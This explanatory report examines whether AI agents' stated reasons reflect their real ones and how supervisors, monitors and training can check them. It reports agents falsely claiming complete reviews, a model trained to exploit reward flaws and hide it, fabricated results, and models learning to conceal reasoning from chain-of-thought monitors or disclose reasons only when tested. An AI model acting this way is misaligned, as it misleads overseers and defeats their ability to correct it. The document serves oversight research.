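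*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reached a similar result by asking a monitor model to pick the true description of an activation from a set of alternatives. The monitor succeeded every time when the alternatives described other activations. But when they were fluent versions of the true description with one, two or four claims made false, it chose the true one in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. This fits Šekrst and Geld's objection that a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. A supervisor therefore can't rely on a monitor to spot one false detail in an otherwise accurate description.

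Oracles give short answers, which makes their confidence easier to study. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested several ways of measuring that confidence in the guessing game, with 20 possible secret words. They asked the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, asked the same question 20 times and counted how often the most common answer came up, or had the oracle score all 20 words. The last three columns of the table give the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

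| Oracle | Right answers, free text | Right answers, from the list | Stated number | Agreement over 20 answers | Scores for listed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was uninformative. Gemma-2-9B reported a confidence of 100 on essentially every question, and Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong. In one example with the secret word "blue", an oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement across repeated answers gave 75% for the right one and 10% for the wrong one. An interface should therefore never show an oracle's own "95% sure" beside an approve button.

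Giving oracles a list of possible answers improved both accuracy and confidence. In free text, they often wrote generic words such as "secret" or "password", even though some information about the right word was present. But a list helps only if it includes the true answer. Suppose a supervisor offers three reasons for cancelling licence A (the directory, the login log and the price), but the agent chose it because its name resembles that of a dropped program. The scores would still add up to 100%, and one of the three wrong reasons might score well above the others. Torrielli and colleagues point out that auditors looking for an unknown hidden aim have no list to offer, and recommend repeated answers in that case.

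### Reading models that have changed

Companies often adapt a general model to a particular job, which changes its activations. Training a new verbaliser for each adapted copy can cost more than the audit itself, according to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), so auditors are likely to use one trained on the original model. A new verbaliser could also be worse than the existing one.

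Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on models that each kept one of five secret words. They expected an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to become good at finding "leaf". For models that gave helpful hints and whose extra training covered only the game, the results were the reverse:

| Oracle trained on | Secret word named exactly |
|---|---|
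| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% |

A simple classifier could still identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations, so the failure came later, when the oracle turned this information into an answer. Undoing the oracle's training in a group of middle layers made the word more likely to appear. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the leaf oracle had much more trouble with "leaf" than with "moon".

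Bersia and Gaintseva studied one model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret. A plausible explanation is that "leaf" was present in every training example, whatever the right answer was, so the oracle learned to disregard it. An agent's permanent habits would also be present in every example. If the office agent always favoured cancelling licences from small suppliers, an oracle trained on that agent might be the one least likely to mention it, so a supervisor shouldn't conclude that the habit is absent because the oracle doesn't report it.

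### What the repairs improve

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits reading a model's internal state into two steps. One model reconstructs the source text from an activation without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions using only that text. If an answer is wrong, a person can check the reconstructed text to see whether the fact was missing or the second model failed to use it.

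The researchers tested the new method on one-sentence summaries of patients' notes. Earlier question-answering verbalisers invented a patient's name in 87% to 99% of cases, and the new method did so in 10%. It rarely gave the right name either (3%, compared with 1% to 9% for the others), so it mostly replaced false names with no name. This is better for a supervisor, who can see that the name is missing. But the new method got the patient's sex right only 70% of the time, no better than answering with no information, while the older methods were nearly always right.

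Bazzani and Mossing let their verbaliser read many layers of the target at once and draw on earlier tokens. In a short final stage of training, they also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, which made the explanations considerably more accurate. When they applied this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and heavily hedged, since a verbaliser can avoid false claims by claiming very little.

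Both repairs measure truth against the text the target was reading, so they improve accuracy about the input, which the supervisor usually has already. A verbaliser could describe the directory page perfectly and still be wrong about whether the agent relied on it.

Dingeto changes the target instead of the verbaliser. While the target trains, small added predictors have to read chosen facts from its activations, which pushes the target to store those facts in an easily readable form. An independent classifier can then check what the verbaliser claims about them. In a very small language model, the classifier ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. When an adversary rewrote explanations to include false claims while keeping a good reconstruction score, the classifier still ranked true claims above the false ones 95% of the time, while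 one for an ordinary model fell to chance.

But the developers have to choose the facts in advance. They might make it easy to check which source the agent read last, but not whether it acted for a reason that nobody thought of. Even if a fact is easy to read from an activation, the agent may not have used it.

### Auditors have more time

Anthropic's experiments tested whether verbalisers help auditors, who investigate a model before its release. In the main test, a language-model agent acted as the auditor and had to find out why a version of Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. The researchers had trained this version to exploit known flaws in the system that scores a model's answers, and to conceal that it did so. Auditors with a verbaliser found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, while those with other tools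 did so in less than 3%.

That is a clear improvement, although even the better auditors failed about six times in seven. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights contained the same knowledge of the model's flaws. Some of what it reported may have come from that knowledge rather than from the activations. This would matter to a supervisor asking what influenced a particular action, though it hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to discover the motive.

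Auditors can also treat an explanation as a lead and check it by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Explanations of its internal state repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the reply, so the researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English with answers still in the original language. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had relied on an answer it had already worked out. A separate method for tracing influences inside the network supported this account.

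A person supervising a live agent would have to do such checks while an action waits for approval. The verbaliser also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining a 10,000-token run would take about five million tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical even for one long transcript. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average, which needs far fewer explanations. They tested this on office tasks in which a broken tool made the job impossible and Qwen faked a result without admitting it. Phrases in the explanations, such as "mock license records", sometimes revealed this. Averaging helped as long as the stretch was no longer than the invented passage, but it made it harder to find a secret word that was present only briefly. A supervisor would need some idea of what she was looking for in order to choose the right length.

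## Does training make descriptions more or less faithful?

Training can make descriptions more or less faithful, depending on what developers check before they reward the agent. If they see only the agent's account of its work, the agent can get more reward by improving the account than by improving the work. If they check the account against a record of the work, or reward the agent for doing what it wrote it would do, descriptions can become more reliable. But so far researchers have mostly trained agents to make their words match their actions, and words can match an action without having led to it.

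### Rewarding good news

Suppose a company is choosing which of two office agents to develop further. Agent A succeeds at 80% of its tasks and reports its failures. Agent B succeeds at 60% and always reports success. A rater who sees only the reports gives one point for each reported success and none for each reported failure.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 80% | 60% |
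| Average rating | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Rating above the true success rate | 0 | 0.4 |

The rater prefers agent B, so training on her ratings would push any agent towards B's behaviour. Distrusting both agents equally doesn't change her preference. If she gives half a point for every reported success, agent A averages 0.4 and agent B 0.5. To prefer A, she would have to know that A's reports are always true and B's are true only 60% of the time, which she can't learn from the reports alone.

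Agents already in use overstate their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service, and compared the agents' final reports with the logs. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though seeing one distinctive line of a file counted as opening it. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

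Smyth and colleagues cite other researchers who suspect that training rewards apparent success. Their own experiment tested finished models, so it can't show whether training caused the false claims.

### Checking reports against the record

The rater can change which agent comes out ahead by checking some of the reports. Suppose she compares 10% of them with the record and deducts six points for each false one:

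- Agent A: 0.8
- Agent B: 1 − (0.4 × 0.1 × 6) = 0.76

Agent A now wins narrowly, but a deduction of five points would make the two tie. The checks also have to be accurate. If she wrongly penalises more than a third of the true success reports she checks, agent B wins again, because agent A reports more true successes and so loses more points to these mistakes.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train a second model, the monitor, to check the full log for deception. A verifier then judges the monitor's claim. The monitor gains points for detecting real deception, gets zero for correctly finding none, and loses points for a false accusation or a missed deception. The agent loses reward whenever the verifier confirms an accusation.

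Li and colleagues prove that if the verifier is perfect and the penalty exceeds what the agent can gain by deceiving, the agent's best strategy is not to deceive. The result also holds for an imperfect verifier if its average score for any claim is off by less than c/2, where c is the number of points a correct accusation is worth, and the penalty is still large enough.

They tested the method on small models, with at most eight billion parameters. It reduced deception in a role-playing task by 26.0% more than the best alternative. It also improved success without deception by 15.3% in searching tasks and 39.8% in shopping tasks. "Faithful" here means the full log contains no deception for the monitor to expose. An agent that cancelled a licence for a reason it never wrote down could pass this test, since the log might contain no sign of that reason.

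### Feedback from someone who sees only part of the work

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which many developers use, people compare pairs of outputs. A program infers from their choices how much they value each kind of outcome, and training steers the model towards outcomes with high inferred value. The standard method assumes that people see everything that matters. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when people see only part of it.

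In their theory, each course of events has a true value, and the rater sees only an observation of it, such as a log. She forms a belief about what happened and judges the observation by the value she expects. Training then favours whatever raises this expected value. It can differ from the true value in two directions:

- Overestimation error = expected value − true value, or zero if this is negative
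- Underestimation error = true value − expected value, or zero if this is negative

Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing an agent's behaviour with some reference behaviour, usually the truly best one. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better than the reference and has a higher average overestimation error. Agent B shows this fault relative to agent A, since it scores 1.0 against 0.8 and has an overestimation error of 0.4 against zero. In overjustification, the agent lowers the underestimation error but does worse work. Their example is a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it describing last week's work. The adviser is well informed, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

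They prove that at least one of these faults must occur whenever three conditions hold:

1. What happened fully determines what the rater sees, with no random noise.
2. The behaviour that looks best to her is not truly the best.
3. The truly best behaviour does not look best to her.

The proof concerns the behaviour that training would reach with unlimited comparisons, so real training may stop short of it.

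Which fault appears can depend on how suspicious the rater is. In one simulated example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log. When the log shows nothing, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error. If she rarely suspects a hidden error, the agent's best strategy is to hide errors. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the rater suspects that a missing message means the agent skipped the work, the agent does best to produce a log that is accurate but longer than she wants to read.

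The theory covers what a rater can see of the agent's surroundings. Lang and colleagues mention, but do not cover, agents that report on their own performance, such as one that manages people's money and falsely tells them the money is growing. The example of agents A and B extends the theory to such agents by treating each report as part of what happened.

### Can training allow for the rater's beliefs?

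If developers knew what the rater believed when she gave each rating, they could interpret her ratings better. Suppose the report "licence cancelled" leaves her thinking it equally likely that the agent warned the users and that it didn't. She rates it 5 out of 10:

5 = (0.5 × value with a warning) + (0.5 × value without one)

This rating would fit a value of 9 with a warning and 1 without, but it would also fit a value of 1 with a warning and 9 without. A program that inferred the second pair would train the agent not to warn anyone. If the rater also sees a case that includes a copy of the warning and rates it 9, only the first pair fits.

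Lang and colleagues call the leftover uncertainty the ambiguity. It consists of every change to the true values that would leave all of the rater's expected values the same. The true values are recoverable when the only such change is no change at all. In their notation:

ker **B** ∩ im **Γ** = {0}

**B** converts the values of courses of events into the rater's expected values, and its kernel contains the changes to those values that she would never notice. The image of **Γ** contains the value assignments that are possible in the setting. When the kernel and the image share only zero, her choices determine the true values up to a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

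Researchers compared ordinary training with training that accounted for the rater's beliefs in four small simulations. Ordinary training never found the truly best behaviour, while training that accounted for those beliefs found it in three simulations. The researchers attributed one of these successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained.

Nobody could write down a rater's beliefs about every possible course of events in a real office. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe her beliefs in terms of a few features. Her rating is the sum of each feature's value multiplied by how strongly she believes the feature is present. One of their examples is a code reviewer who misses a security flaw. With invented values of +2 for working code and −5 for a flaw, it goes like this:

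| Program | What the reviewer believes | Her rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, with an obvious flaw | It works but has a flaw | 2 − 5 = −3 | −3 |
| Works, with a hidden flaw | It works | 2 | −3 |

If she never notices a flaw in any program, her ratings contain no information about how much she dislikes flaws, and the program that infers her values could even infer that she likes them. If she notices the obvious flaw, the inferring program can infer the −5. It can then correct her rating of the other program, provided it has information that she missed the flaw there.

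Lang and Forré call a model of the rater's beliefs "complete" when no ambiguity remains. A model is complete if the true features of every possible output can be written as a weighted sum of the feature combinations she believes she has seen. This condition is also necessary if nothing is known about her values in advance. The model can therefore be complete even if she is wrong about individual cases, as long as her beliefs across all of them cover every feature that matters.

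But the theory assumes that developers know the true features as well as the believed ones. In the code example, developers would need a way to detect the hidden flaw that the reviewer missed. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to approximate both sets of features, but they haven't tested this.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that an agent can learn, every "robustly capable" agent learns to report what the evaluator believes. The second reporter in Christiano and colleagues' thought experiment about the vault behaves this way. The theorem concerns an idealised agent, so it doesn't establish how often today's agents do this, but it suggests that a more capable agent won't become honest under such feedback just because it knows more.

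### Penalising "bad thoughts"

When a monitor catches an agent planning something wrong in its chain of thought, developers might want to penalise the agent during training for writing such plans. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the company's finding that models directly penalised for "bad thoughts" during training could learn to hide their thinking and still misbehave.

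For example, suppose the office agent earns 0.8 points for warning users before a cancellation and 1 point for skipping the warning, which is faster. Developers can deduct two points either when the agent writes that it will skip the warning or when the record contains no warning.

| What the agent does | No penalty | Penalty for the words | Penalty for the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns the users | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
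| Skips the warning and writes that it will | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Skips the warning without writing so | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If training penalises an agent for mentioning that it skipped a warning to users, the agent gets the most reward by skipping the warning and not mentioning it. Penalising the skipped warning itself makes warning users the best choice, but this requires a record that shows whether the agent sent the warning. Without such a record, developers may be tempted to penalise the mention instead.

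OpenAI put no direct pressure on the chain of thought when it trained the two gpt-oss models. Developers can avoid such pressure by hiding the reasoning from the person or automated grader that assigns the reward. Indirect pressure may remain, because the same network produces the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding the answer can also change the reasoning.

This policy also has a drawback for supervisors. OpenAI warns that unrestricted chains of thought can contain false statements and language that breaks its safety policies, and advises developers to filter, moderate or summarise them before showing them to users. A summary written by another model can be unfaithful even when the original text is faithful, and developers may want to train that model for readability and tone.

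### Training a car to drive as it reasons

Developers can also use training to tie an agent's actions more closely to its words. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* with driving models that take in camera images, write brief reasoning and then produce a path for the car. They first compared two versions of an existing driving model, one of which had been trained further with rewards for accurate paths. In 200 scenes, the rewarded version often chose better paths even when its reasoning had not improved or had got worse.

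They then define what it would mean for a model to generate an action through its reasoning instead of alongside it:

camera image → scene description → justification → manoeuvre → path

Each step may depend only on the one before it. If somebody changes the manoeuvre from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car's path must turn right, whatever the image shows. This is a stricter version of the uptake test from the fifth section.

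Foutter and colleagues consider it impractical to train for this directly, because it requires overwriting the reasoning and running the model again. They train for a consequence of it instead, which is that the steps should be consistent with one another. A critic model called Pinocchio makes five checks:

- Does the scene description match the image?
- Does the justification follow from the scene?
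- Does the manoeuvre follow from the justification?
- Does the path carry out the manoeuvre?
- Does the path fit the justification?

The critic learned from labels written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. These labels agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. The driving model then trained on about 100,000 scenes from the United States, with rewards for an accurate path, consistent reasoning and the right format. The table gives results for about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Path error is the average distance between the model's path and an expert driver's path.

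| Training | Path error | All five checks passed | Path fits the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reward for reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

The Pinocchio model was the most consistent, but its path error was slightly higher than that of the model rewarded only for accurate paths. The model rewarded only for paths still became much more consistent than it was after learning from examples alone, so rewarding good actions doesn't always make descriptions worse. Part of Pinocchio's lead may come from the scoring, since Gemini both supplied the critic's labels and judged the final results.

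To test unusual situations, the researchers edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 German scenes. The Pinocchio model recognised the hazard and responded accordingly in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a leading driving model. That is about five scenes against three, a difference the paper describes as a 1.6-fold improvement.

The edited scenes don't establish whether the reasoning causes the action, though Foutter and colleagues present them as a direct test of this. Adding a cyclist changes the image, and the model could respond to the image separately in its reasoning and its path. They would need to change the words while keeping the image the same to test whether the path depends on the reasoning. They acknowledge that a model can pass every consistency check while computing its path in a way that bypasses the text. It is still an improvement for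 passengers if a car that announces it will slow down then does so.

### Phone agents that stop when the evidence is missing

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use "faithful" differently in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*. Their agents operate a phone by reading the screen, writing their reasoning and then tapping or typing. A step is faithful if the screen and the user's instruction support it and the action matches the stated intention. When the evidence is missing or contradictory, the agent should go back, return to the home screen or stop.

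The researchers created "traps" by covering parts of the screen, altering its content or changing the user's goal, so that the originally correct action no longer made sense. The agent learned first from examples that included traps, then from trial and reward. The reward combined a score for taking the right action with a rule-based score for matching the stated intention.

| Agent | Trap steps correct | Ordinary steps correct |
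|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.9% | 60.4% |
| After learning from examples | 71.2% | 60.6% |
| After trial and reward as well | 80.2% | 65.6% |
| Full training, but without traps | 16.8% | 67.1% |

The improvement came almost entirely from training on traps. The reward for matching words to actions raised performance on trap steps by only 1.6 percentage points (from 78.6% to 80.2%) and lowered it on ordinary steps by 0.7 points. The agent mostly learned what to do when the screen didn't support the next step. This makes it safer but provides little evidence about whether its written reasons are its real ones.

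The agent may also have learned to stop too readily in unfamiliar settings. When the researchers trained it on one collection of phone tasks and tested it on another, its success on traps rose from 7.5% to 76.7%, but its success on ordinary steps fell from 53.3% to 35.1%. When they swapped the two collections, success on ordinary steps fell from 61.5% to 50.7%. A supervisor would see fewer reckless actions, but she might have to step in on more tasks that the agent could have finished alone.

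None of these methods rewards an agent for disclosing a reason that does not show in its words, its actions or the record, such as a preference for cancelling licences from small suppliers.

### GPT-6 Astra is better behaved but harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it more reliably stays within its permissions and respects security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

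The overview also reports that Astra is less monitorable. It has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and it stresses that the findings come largely from these adversarial tests. OpenAI still calls preserving chain-of-thought monitorability a core research goal, but concludes that developers also need ways to audit a model that don't rely on its chain of thought.

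Better behaviour doesn't necessarily make up for worse monitoring. Suppose an older model takes 100 harmful actions in a month and its monitor catches 90% of them, while a newer model takes 50 and its monitor catches 70%. The newer model would then have 15 undetected harmful actions, compared with 10 for the older one.

- Older model: 100 × 0.10 = 10 harmful actions go unnoticed
- Newer model: 50 × 0.30 = 15 harmful actions go unnoticed

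The newer model does half as much harm before anyone intervenes, but more of that harm goes undetected. Lower monitorability can also make a model look better behaved than it is. If some of the flags in OpenAI's simulation came from reading the chain of thought, a model whose chain of thought revealed less would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

Astra's design has caused a separate dispute. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, explains that part of the model uses "recurrent depth", or a looped transformer. An ordinary language model passes information through its layers once for each word or part of a word it writes, while a looped model repeats some of those layers several times first. This can save a lot of computing, but the model produces no readable text between passes. The design also weakens the argument from the sixth section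 that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning, because a looped model can do more work before it has to write anything.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that if reports of the design were true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called it "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

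Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Pachocki expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to such design changes. If he is right, avoiding looped models wouldn't be enough to preserve this kind of monitoring. The reported drop in monitorability can't settle the argument, because Astra differs from Sol in its training and abilities as well as its design. A fairer test would compare two models that differed only in the looping, but neither side cites such a test in Kahn's account.

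Several critics worry less about Astra than about what other companies will do next. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical requirements.

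## How should a supervisor use a description that may be unfaithful?

The company that runs the office agent has to decide whether to show the agent's supervisor its stated reasons, knowing that some are false or incomplete. A description can expose errors she would otherwise miss, but one that shows no sign of error can make her check less carefully. A short calculation shows which effect is larger.

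### When does a description help?

Call an action an error if the supervisor ought to stop it. Three quantities matter:

- r is the share of errors that the description reveals, for example by naming a directory that she knows is out of date.
- q₀ is the share of errors she catches from the records when she has no description.
- q₁ is the share she catches when she has a description and it looks clean.

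Assume for now that she catches every error the description reveals. She then misses an error only if the description hides it and she also fails to find it in the records:

- Share missed with the description: (1 − r)(1 − q₁)
- Share missed without it: 1 − q₀

The description helps only when the first number is below the second, which means:

r > (q₀ − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₁)

In an invented example, a supervisor catches 80% of errors when she sees no description (q₀ = 0.8) and 40% of the errors that a description fails to reveal (q₁ = 0.4). The description has to reveal more than 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two thirds, of the errors to help her. If it reveals only 30%, she misses 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of errors, compared with 20% if the company had shown her nothing.

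| Caught without a description (q₀) | Caught when it looks clean (q₁) | Share it must reveal (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | more than 67% |
| 80% | 70% | more than 33% |
| 50% | 40% | more than 17% |
| 50% | 50% | anything above zero |

A careful supervisor has more to lose from a poor description than a careless supervisor does. The people in the third section typically caught about half of the errors, but most of them could read the agent's text, so their results don't measure q₀ and aren't good evidence that the lower rows are more realistic. A description could also raise q₁ above q₀ if it saved the supervisor time and she spent that time on the records. It would then help whatever the value of r.

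### Do the assumptions hold?

People don't catch every error that they have evidence of. In the experiment with planted bugs, programmers recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 tasks where they had produced evidence of it, or 86%. If the supervisor catches a share c of the revealed errors, the condition becomes:

r > (q₀ − q₁) ÷ (c − q₁)

With c = 0.86 and the first row's values, the description has to reveal 87% of errors instead of 67%. If c were no higher than q₀, even a description that revealed every error wouldn't help.

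The formula also makes it easy to blame the supervisor unfairly for a low q₁. Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 easy and 50 hard. From the records alone, she would find all the easy ones and 30 of the hard ones. The description reveals all the easy errors and none of the hard ones, so r is 50%. She still misses 20 errors, but q₁ drops to 60% because only hard errors are left for her to find. A description helps by revealing errors she would have missed, but r also counts those she would have found anyway.

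Finally, the calculation counts all errors equally and leaves out the good actions she blocks because their descriptions sound suspicious. A company could weight each error by the damage it would do. A description that revealed every misspelt email but no mistaken deletions would then score badly.

None of the experiments on people in the earlier sections measured all three quantities. The RoboLeader experiment came closest. Participants caught 46% of the wrong suggestions when no reasons were given and 81% when they were, but the reasons were scripted and could not misreport the agent. In the Magentic-UI studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that focusing on the agent's steps could justify overreliance, which would lower q₁, but they didn't measure by how much.

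### Estimating r with planted errors

The company can estimate r by creating errors itself. A tester sets up a copy of the agent in a safe environment and plants a false fact, such as a directory entry that lists a current employee as gone. She then does the following:

1. She runs the agent several times with the false fact and several times without it, and keeps only the cases where the fact leads to a wrong action.
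2. She shows each description to somebody who doesn't know what she planted, and asks what error it reveals, if any.
3. She divides the number of errors revealed by the number of cases she kept.

The second step needs a reader like the real supervisor, because the result depends on who judges, as Young's two scoring methods showed.

A small test gives an imprecise estimate. If the descriptions reveal 28 of 40 planted errors, the estimate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82%. That includes the two-thirds threshold, so the company wouldn't know whether to show the descriptions. Even with 280 out of 400, the interval would be 65% to 74%, which still includes the threshold.

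It may be better to skip r and count missed errors directly. The tester shows supervisors the description for a random half of the planted errors and hides it for the other half. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, she needs about 65 errors in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 42% and 20%. To detect an improvement from 20% to 15%, she needs about 900 in each half. The comparison includes the effect of any complacency that the descriptions cause, as long as the supervisors work at their normal pace.

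Planted errors are a poor guide to rare ones. If a tester plants an error in every tenth action, supervisors find one every few minutes and stay alert. They may be less alert when only one action in a thousand is harmful, in which case the test would overstate both q₀ and q₁. The tester also can't plant kinds of error she hasn't thought of. A kind that makes up 1% of errors hardly affects the average r, but it could cause most of the damage if each such error deletes a whole department's files.

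Strategic errors are worse, because the agent may recognise the test. An agent that concealed its reasons only when it expected nobody to check would score r = 1 in the test and perhaps close to zero at work. A hidden aim also comes from the agent's training, not from outside it like a false directory entry. To test for hidden aims, developers would therefore have to train a copy of the agent to have one, as Anthropic did with Haiku 3.5, and the result might not hold for other aims.

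The tester can reduce these problems by reusing errors from real incidents and planting them among ordinary work. Developers should not train the agent on the same tests, since it could learn to disclose only planted errors.

### Treating a stated reason as a hypothesis

Until the company has good estimates, its supervisor should read "no logins in 90 days" as a hypothesis about why the agent chose A. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should not discard written reasoning because it is imperfectly faithful, but should measure its faithfulness instead of assuming it. The paper cites Zaman and Srivastava's argument that many faithfulness tests are too strict because they require a model to mention every influence, even one that works through the written reasoning.

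Reading a description is, on its own, a weak way to test whether it is faithful. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) warns that "a retrievable statement of reasoning is not retrievable reasoning". It proposes scoring an agent's account of its reasoning by changing something and comparing the results, never by inspection alone.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows inspection can fail badly. Three models analysed pieces of code for security flaws. A jury of three other language models then read the code, the written reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, and classified each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the main model, the jury agreed with the human label 42% of the time, while answering "correct" every time would have scored 53%. Across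 all three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

In one of these, the model wrongly claimed that null characters, which mark the end of a text in the C programming language, would make a program reserve too little memory. The functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, so the program reserves enough. The jury accepted the claim unanimously. When Li and colleagues required jurors to quote code as evidence, the jury accepted almost nothing.

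An independent expert with the same material agreed moderately with the original human labels, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The jury scored about 0.15. But only two people judged one model's work in this comparison, and both knew the right answer, which a supervisor usually doesn't.

### Records, predictions and confidence

A supervisor can test a stated reason more easily if the record is next to it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) counts a result as verifiable only if evidence "outside the model's own narrative" can confirm it. The paper points out that a narrow coding agent whose work comes with tests and a list of changes may therefore be more verifiable than a stronger agent that clicks through an account. For licence A, the display could put the stated reason, "no logins in 90 days", beside the agent's query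 to the login log, the time of the query and the number of results, all copied from the record.

There is little evidence that linking claims to records helps people catch errors. Users of the redesigned Magentic-UI, which linked its claims to screenshots, apparently caught no more errors than before. The jury had all the relevant material and still failed. To check a description against records, someone has to know what to look for.

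With a prediction, the supervisor knows what to look for. "Nobody needs A" is hard to check before the cancellation, but she can check "the full log shows no sign-ins by any route since July" in a minute. ANTE's forecasts have the same advantage, though nobody has tested them with supervisors.

A correct prediction about the log supports the agent's belief about A, but it doesn't show that this belief led to the cancellation. To show that, the supervisor needs a prediction about what the agent would do, such as "I would cancel A even if the directory listed its users as current staff". She can test this by running a copy of the agent with the directory entry corrected. Doing this for every action would take too long, but she can do it for a sample.

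Showing confidence could help her decide which reasons to check first, provided that the numbers are calibrated, so that about 80% of the statements marked 80% are true. Oracles' stated confidence was poorly calibrated, so the software should calculate the number from repeated answers or past accuracy. It should also show separately how likely the agent's belief is to be true and how likely the agent is to have acted on it. The agent may be 95% likely to be right that nobody uses A, but only 60% likely to have chosen A for that reason. Developers can calibrate the first number against later complaints from users, but the second requires experiments like the one with the directory entry.

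The experiments with unmanned vehicles gave mixed support for displaying uncertainty, and participants didn't see any estimate of how likely a stated reason was to be the real one.

### Checks before irreversible actions

An irreversible action needs a check that doesn't depend on the agent's stated reason. Before the supplier deletes the files of licence A's users, the software could require a backup of the files and a complete, recent search of the login log that finds no logins. This protects the files even if the agent's reason is false, but it fails if the log omits a sign-in route or the agent can alter the log.

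*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, October 2026) measured what a check before each irreversible action can achieve. Language-model agents did back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding customers for late deliveries. The supervisors were also language models, not people. A supervisor could replace one of the agent's actions. The software then restored the shop to the moment before that action, carried out the replacement and let the same agent continue, five times in all.

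An agent may succeed on a second try without help. The software therefore also repeated the original action from the same moment and let the agent continue five times. This serves as a placebo:

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after repeating the original action

In one run, the agent failed because an email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Seven models replaced the email with one that led to success in all five continuations. The original action led to success in only one of five, so the causal repair was 80 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier, and the agent then failed all five times. When the software repeated the original refund, the agent succeeded in three of five continuations, so the change lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points.

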